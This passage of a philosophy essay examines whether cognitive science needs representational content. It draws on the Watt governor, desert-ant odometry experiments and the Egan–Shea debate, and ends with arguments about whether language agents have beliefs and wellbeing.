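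Here θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, θ″ is the rate at which θ′ changes, Ω is the speed of the spindle, l is the length of the arms, g is the strength of gravity and r is the friction at the hinges. A second equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on θ. When the arms are steady, θ′ and θ″ are zero and cos θ = g/(lΩ²). Arms half a metre long then hang at 39 degrees if the spindle turns 0.8 times a second, and at 60 degrees if it turns once a second.

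The angle of the arms therefore shares a lot of information with the engine's speed, and on the correlation view the arms have a model of it. Van Gelder denies that they represent it. He points out that angle and speed match simply only while the engine is steady. He also argues that the arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and that "represents" is too simple a term to describe this relationship. The point about steadiness is weak, because a thermometer also lags behind a sudden change. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the arms control the valve precisely because their angle varies with the speed, as a representation of speed should.

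Both sides can use the same equations, but the equations don't distinguish success from failure. If someone reversed the linkage, so that a fast engine got more steam, similar equations would describe the engine as it ran out of control, and nothing in them would show that this was a fault.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built working robots in the same spirit. He connected sensors to motors in layers. One layer kept the robot away from obstacles and another made it wander, but no layer supplied a map to a central planner. Randall Beer evolved simulated agents, including one that caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds. He explained its behaviour by tracing how its network, its position and the falling object changed together. Marstaller and colleagues used a very similar block-catching task, but measured how much information the agents' memories added to what their senses provided.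 The two kinds of analysis are compatible, and neither requires the agents' internal states to have content.

Explanations that avoid representations are most convincing when the agent is in contact with whatever it responds to, as a governor always is with its engine. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called some other problems "representation-hungry" because they involve things that are absent or that have no simple effect on the senses. An animal on its way home, for example, may have no contact with its nest.

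### Detectors and maps

William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) argues that anyone who calls a state a "representation" must show that it works as one, and not just that it reliably responds to one thing and causes another. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* that calling a detector a representation doesn't help explain how it works. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement makes the gun fire. The pin's movement correlates with the trigger's, and the designer put the pin there because of this connection. But calling the pin a representation of the trigger adds nothing to the explanation. The same may be true of a nerve cell that fires when an edge appears and so activates the next cell.

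Ramsey thinks that maps and models do pass. One of his examples is a toy car that has to get round an S-shaped track. It could have feelers that turn the wheels whenever they touch a wall. Or it could carry a card with an S-shaped groove, and a rod that follows the groove could steer the wheels. The card works because the groove has the same shape as the track, so the car uses it much as a driver uses a map.

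This distinction excludes many states that the correlation view accepts, regardless of how many bits they carry. But it may not be sharp. Alex Morgan has argued that detectors can also share structure with what they detect. The liquid in a thermometer, for example, rises and falls with the temperature. If that counts as shared structure, the difference between the feelers and the card depends on how the car uses them.

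### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, takes a middle position. She thinks the vehicles are real, since the brain does contain physical states that take part in computations. But she denies that their content is part of the scientific theory. Egan, in *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, makes three claims:

1. Treating a state as a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about.
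2. Content is not essential to a mental state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People always attribute content for practical reasons. It helps them to describe, or "gloss", features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

On the second claim, Egan explains in *How to Think about Mental Content* that a state has its content essentially if it would be a different type of state with different content or none.

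Suppose a scientist wants to explain how people see the edges of objects. On Egan's account, the theory proper first identifies a mathematical function that part of the visual system computes. This function takes the light intensity at each point of an image and gives the rate at which intensity changes across the image. The theory then describes the steps and structures that carry out the computation. It also includes what Egan calls an ecological component, general facts about the environment such as the fact that sharp changes in intensity usually occur at the edges of objects. These facts explain why computing the function lets people find edges, so Egan thinks the explanation is complete without the claim that a state represents an edge.

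She keeps that statement, the gloss, because it connects the theory to the ability the scientist set out to explain. People describe seeing as knowing where things are, which can go right or wrong, whereas the theory describes only causes. If the scientist says that a certain state represents an edge, they can call a run of the process accurate when the state has its normal cause and mistaken when it has some other cause. But a state can be accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss, and different explanatory purposes can justify different glosses.

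One reader of the précis objected that scientists can't pick out the relevant correlations without already interpreting the system, because even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation. Egan agreed that scientists start by describing an ability in terms of content, but she denied that their explanation of it must use the same terms. This seems right as far as it goes, since someone can ask why a clock is slow and end up with an explanation that mentions only springs and friction.

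### Ants on stilts

Desert ants are a good test of what talk of representations adds. An ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* may wander more than 100 metres looking for food and then run straight back to its nest. It gets its direction from the sky and somehow adds up the distances it has walked. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested whether it measures distance by its strides.

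Researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. They caught the ants there and either glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts or cut the legs down to stumps. They then put each ant into a longer channel and noted where it stopped running and began to search back and forth for the nest. Later they repeated the test with ants that had also walked out to the feeder on their altered legs.

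| Legs on the way home | Outward trip on normal legs | Outward trip on altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Cut halfway up the shin | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

An explanation in terms of representation might be that the ant estimates its distance from the nest by adding up its strides. On this account, an ant on stilts treats each long stride as a normal one, so it underestimates how far it has walked and runs past the place where the nest should be.

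The same explanation without representation would be that each stride on the way out adds an amount to some quantity in the ant's nervous system, and each stride on the way home subtracts an amount. The ant begins to search when the quantity returns to its starting value. Stilts lengthen the strides without a matching change in the amount each one subtracts.

Both explanations make the same prediction:

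distance home = distance out × (stride length on the way home ÷ stride length on the way out).

If the legs are the same length in both directions, the ratio is 1 and the ant should search near the nest, as the last column shows. If the researchers let an ant walk out on stilts and removed them at the feeder, both explanations would predict a search at about 10 ÷ 1.5 = 6.7 metres, assuming that stilts lengthen a run by half, as they did in the first test.

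One can't derive such a prediction from "the ant misjudges the distance" alone, because it doesn't specify the direction or size of the error. Wittlinger and colleagues describe ants on stilts as overestimating travel distance, since they run 15 metres when the distance was 10. One could equally say that the ants underestimate how far they have already run, and the causes and the prediction would be the same.

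The choice of words can even suggest a process that may not have happened. Sohn, in *Ants on Stilts*, reports that after a few days the ants seemed to have reset their pedometers. But they would have searched in the right place without any reset, because they had now taken the same long strides in both directions. To test whether ants adjust to stilts, one could take ants that remembered the feeder's distance from trips on normal legs, keep them on stilts for several days, and then let them look for the feeder in an empty channel. They would search at about 10 metres if they had adjusted and at about 15 if they had not. One can describe both possibilities without mentioning content, by asking whether the amount that each stride adds has changed.

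### Hills, loads and moving ground

Other manipulations show where thinking about content can help. Wittlinger (2006), in *Mechanisms of three-dimensional (3D) path integration in the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis*, describes experiments in which ants walked to a feeder over a series of artificial hills and then ran home on the flat. If the hills sloped at 45 degrees and the feeder was a horizontal distance of 10 metres away, the ants would have walked about 14 metres to reach it. If each stride added the same amount on a slope as on the flat, they should then have run about 14 metres towards home before searching for the nest. In the actual experiments, the ants ran the horizontal distance, so their nervous systems must somehow correct for slopes.

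Someone who thought of the quantity as representing the distance to the nest would have had a reason to expect it to track level distance rather than the total length of the strides, because an ant that returns by another route needs to know the level distance. The two are the same on flat ground, so past correlations there could not have shown which one the quantity tracked. But one can reach the same hypothesis by asking what would bring ants home reliably, which doesn't require any claim about content. The idea of representation is therefore useful for deciding what to test, but it isn't the only useful guide.

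In other cases, speaking of representations helps less than giving the causal details. Loads of up to four times an ant's weight don't disturb its estimate of distance, which counts against the idea that ants measure distance by effort. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* explains that the ants' system accounts for the length of strides as well as their number, since length varies with speed and load. Stilts cause errors because they change stride length in a way that the system doesn't register.

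The ants' errors were also larger than the changes in their strides, which neither of the two simple explanations predicts. High-speed film showed that stilts lengthened the strides by about 32%, after allowing for speed and body size, but the ants ran 50% too far. Cutting the legs halfway up the shin shortened the strides by about 28%, but the ants stopped 44% too soon. This is possibly because ants also use the apparent movement of the ground, which seems to pass faster when an ant on stumps has its eyes closer to it. *Two distance memories in desert ants* (Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer, 2018) treats strides and visual movement as separate ways of measuring distance. But the fine sand on the channel floor gave the ants little to see, and vision had contributed less than 8% in earlier experiments, so it may not account for the whole difference. Calling the result a misjudgement doesn't help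 to test this explanation, but varying the pattern on the floor would.

So in this case we can predict just as much without speaking of representations, but we can no longer call the 15-metre run a mistake. If the state represented the number of strides still to take, the ant on stilts would have made no mistake, because it took roughly the right number.

### Success and failure

Nicholas Shea thinks this classification is part of what needs explaining. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he starts from a very weak notion of correlation, on which a state carries information about anything whose probability it raises or lowers. He doesn't try to explain representational content by strengthening the correlation or by using mutual information, though he thinks mutual information can help explain why a brain processes information in one way and not another.

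He adds a history of success, through natural selection, learning or the animal's own survival, which gives a process its function. A state then represents the condition that directly explains why the behaviour succeeded.

For example, suppose a rat sets off from place L in a maze and finds food, which makes it more likely to take the same route again. A cell in its brain was active when it set off. That activity correlates with being at L, with a small black dot on the floor there, and with seeing certain landmarks at certain angles. The route led to the food because the rat started at L. The dot was a sign that the rat was at L, but it made no difference to whether the route led to food. So the cell's activity represents being at L.

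Earlier stages of a process get their contents less directly. Suppose an animal reaches for moving objects and learns from catching them. One group of its cells responds to the colour of surfaces, another to local movement, and a third combines the two to respond to the direction a whole object is moving. Only the object's direction directly explains why reaching succeeds. The first two groups represent colour and local movement because the third group's correlation with the object's direction depends on their correlations with colour and local movement. Contents therefore have to fit the computation as well as its results.

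On Shea's theory, the ant's state would more plausibly represent the distance to the nest than the number of strides. Ants with this system survived because they stopped at the nest, and a particular number of strides helped only if it got them there. The ant on stilts fails to stop at the nest because its state doesn't match its distance from it.

Egan objects that correlations and causes already explain all this, so content adds nothing to the explanation. In his reply, Shea agrees that robust correlations can explain how an animal reliably brings about a certain result, but says they don't explain why some reliable results count as successes and others don't. Ants on stilts, for example, reliably search at about 15 metres. A full causal account of that search would not explain why it is a failure, just as the governor's equations don't explain why a runaway engine is a failure.

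An opponent could add the missing facts without using the word "represents". They could say that ants that stopped near the nest got home with their food, and ants that stopped elsewhere tended not to, so the first kind became common. But these are most of the facts that, according to Shea, make up the content. The remaining dispute is over whether those facts determine the content or the person giving the explanation chooses it.

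Egan argues that these histories leave open what a state represents, because Shea's preference for direct explanations of success reflects the explainer's interests. Shea replies that whether something is a cause doesn't depend on anyone's interests. An object's volume may correlate with its mass, but only its mass tips the scales. This is a good reply when the alternatives are a place and a black dot. It is less decisive when several descriptions pick out causes of the same success, and Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains. The governor's history, or the ants', may therefore show that something went wrong without showing exactly what the state represented.

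### Three replies to Egan

Johan Heemskerk accepts Egan's standard for including content in a theory, but thinks that some neuroscience meets it. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, discusses a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of cells that help macaques to recognise faces. The researchers described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the colour and texture of the skin. Each cell's response depended on a weighted sum of these numbers:

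response = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀,

where the f's describe the face and the a's are the cell's weights. Some cells gave most weight to shape and others to appearance.

To see the problem this raises for Egan, suppose the numbers 2 and 1 describe a face's shape, and 3 and −1 describe its appearance. A shape cell with weights of 1 and 0.5 on the shape numbers gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. An appearance cell with the same weights on the appearance numbers gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Both cells compute the same kind of function. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao could tell the two types apart only by what they encode, so content was part of the theory. He adds that the positions of the weights don't distinguish the cells, because those positions are arbitrary until someone specifies what each number measures.

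He adds that the rest of the brain must be able to decode the content. Researchers can often extract more information from a cell than other brain areas can, and a change in this extra information would make no difference to the animal. But if cells that responded to face shape began responding to a sound instead, the animal would either stop recognising faces or have to recognise them another way. Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could decode, and that whether the brain decodes faces in the same way needs further testing.

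In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies make a related objection based on how scientists find vehicles. A brain contains an enormous number of signals, and nothing labels some of them as the vehicles. Researchers look for activity that correlates with something they are studying, such as the start of a sound. They provisionally treat the activity as representing it, then revise the content, the computation and the vehicle together. They may decide, for example, that the timing of a cell's signals matters rather than their rate, or that the activity of a whole group of cells does. Mace and Roskies conclude that one can't treat the vehicles as real and their content as a gloss. They expect Egan's view to collapse either into realism about both or into a practical view of both.

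Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that Mace and Roskies have confused content with the evidence for it. The relation between brain activity and a sound is usually causal, and it belongs in the theory. Selecting one of the things the activity correlates with as its content is a further step, which belongs in the gloss. She agrees that a provisional content can help researchers find a vehicle, but this doesn't make the content essential to what they find, and they may revise it once they know the causes better. She also wants theories to apply in environments where the original gloss would make no sense.

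Her answer could be extended to the face cells. The ecological component of the theory could include, as a fact about causes, that some of them respond to shape and others to appearance. This would keep Heemskerk's explanation and rename part of his "content". But his decoding requirement makes this harder to treat as a mere change of name, because it limits which correlations count according to what the brain can use, not what a scientist finds convenient.

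Nico Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, questions the step from indeterminate content to content that depends on our interests. Orlandi points out that being unable to specify exactly what a toad's nerve cells represent doesn't show that they represent nothing. A mechanism's workings and surroundings still exclude many candidates. Orlandi also thinks Egan assumes what she needs to prove when she says the same kind of state could have had a different content. If part of the auditory system computed the same function as part of the visual system, it would be an open question whether their states were of the same kind. The same type of barometer can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where someone puts it.

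Egan compares attributing a belief to measuring a temperature. Saying that an object is at 20°C locates it on a scale, and nobody thinks that heat itself has all the properties of numbers. Similarly, saying that someone believes it is raining uses a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in them, without implying that their brain contains anything like the sentence. Orlandi finds this illuminating but incomplete. Choosing which belief to attribute is not arbitrary in the way that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is. A realist will also ask why "it is raining" picks out the causes that lead someone to take an umbrella and not those that make them laugh. Egan's ecological component partly answers this, since it includes facts about what normally correlates with those causes. But it doesn't by itself distinguish a belief that it is raining from a hope that it is, which was another of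 Orlandi's complaints.

### Beliefs and wellbeing

A biologist who only wants to predict where an ant will search can ignore this, but it matters more when someone's moral standing depends on having beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) asks when an AI system would have wellbeing, meaning that things could go well or badly for it, and starts its answer from theories of belief and desire.

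Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with stored records of observations, goals and plans. In 2023 Park and colleagues put several such agents in a simulated town. One, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most leading theories would credit this agent with beliefs and desires, because it behaves in ways that would achieve its goals if its stored observations were true, and because it has internal sentences with definite content that affect what it does.

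They then turn to theories of what makes a life go well. If wellbeing consists in satisfied desires, an agent with desires can have it. If it includes goods such as knowledge and achievement, an agent with reliable beliefs may have some of them. They also argue against requiring consciousness, and suggest instead that anything capable of having even one such good has wellbeing.

This last principle makes the argument depend on how easily something can have a belief. If correlation were enough, a thermometer would have reliable beliefs about the temperature. Someone who counted reliable belief as knowledge, and knowledge as a good, would have to conclude that the thermometer had wellbeing. It would be harder to argue from desire, because correlation with the temperature doesn't make the thermometer want anything. A defender of the argument could deny that the thermometer's beliefs are justified,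 but would then need to explain what justification requires besides reliability.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't accept such an undemanding notion. They note that some simple versions of the view that belief depends on interpretation might imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires, and they cite Dennett's reply that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than a simpler description would. They doubt that even earthworms meet this condition, since simpler mechanical or neurological explanations probably account for their behavior. They consider self-driving cars much less like adult humans than language agents are, but allow that theories may disagree about such cases.

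They also add a condition to exclude puppets. A marionette could behave as if it had beliefs, but explaining each movement requires appealing to the puppeteer's thoughts about it. They suggest that a system has beliefs and desires of its own only if one can explain its behaviour without appealing to somebody else's thoughts about that behaviour. They use the same condition to deny that Microsoft has beliefs in the relevant sense, because they regard wellbeing for corporations as an unwelcome conclusion. A theory on which every thermometer had beliefs would lead to many more unwelcome conclusions, and it would remove the contrast between language agents and simple devices, which their argument relies on heavily.

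Other philosophers think that even the richer notions don't support the argument. Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, argues that the behaviour and design of language agents raise doubts about whether they have mental states of the relevant sort. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* argues that the leading versions of each main theory of wellbeing don't imply that current systems have it. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, defends the consciousness requirement, arguing that dropping it has more counterintuitive results than keeping it. If wellbeing requires consciousness, beliefs in an undemanding sense would not be enough for it.

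Shea's theory can't settle the matter, because Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states and deals only with simpler cases. Someone could accept that an ant represents the distance to its nest and still not know whether it believes anything. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise treat internal representations as only one of two things to look for in a language model, the other being dispositions to act. A record of the past can lack those dispositions however well it correlates with what happened.
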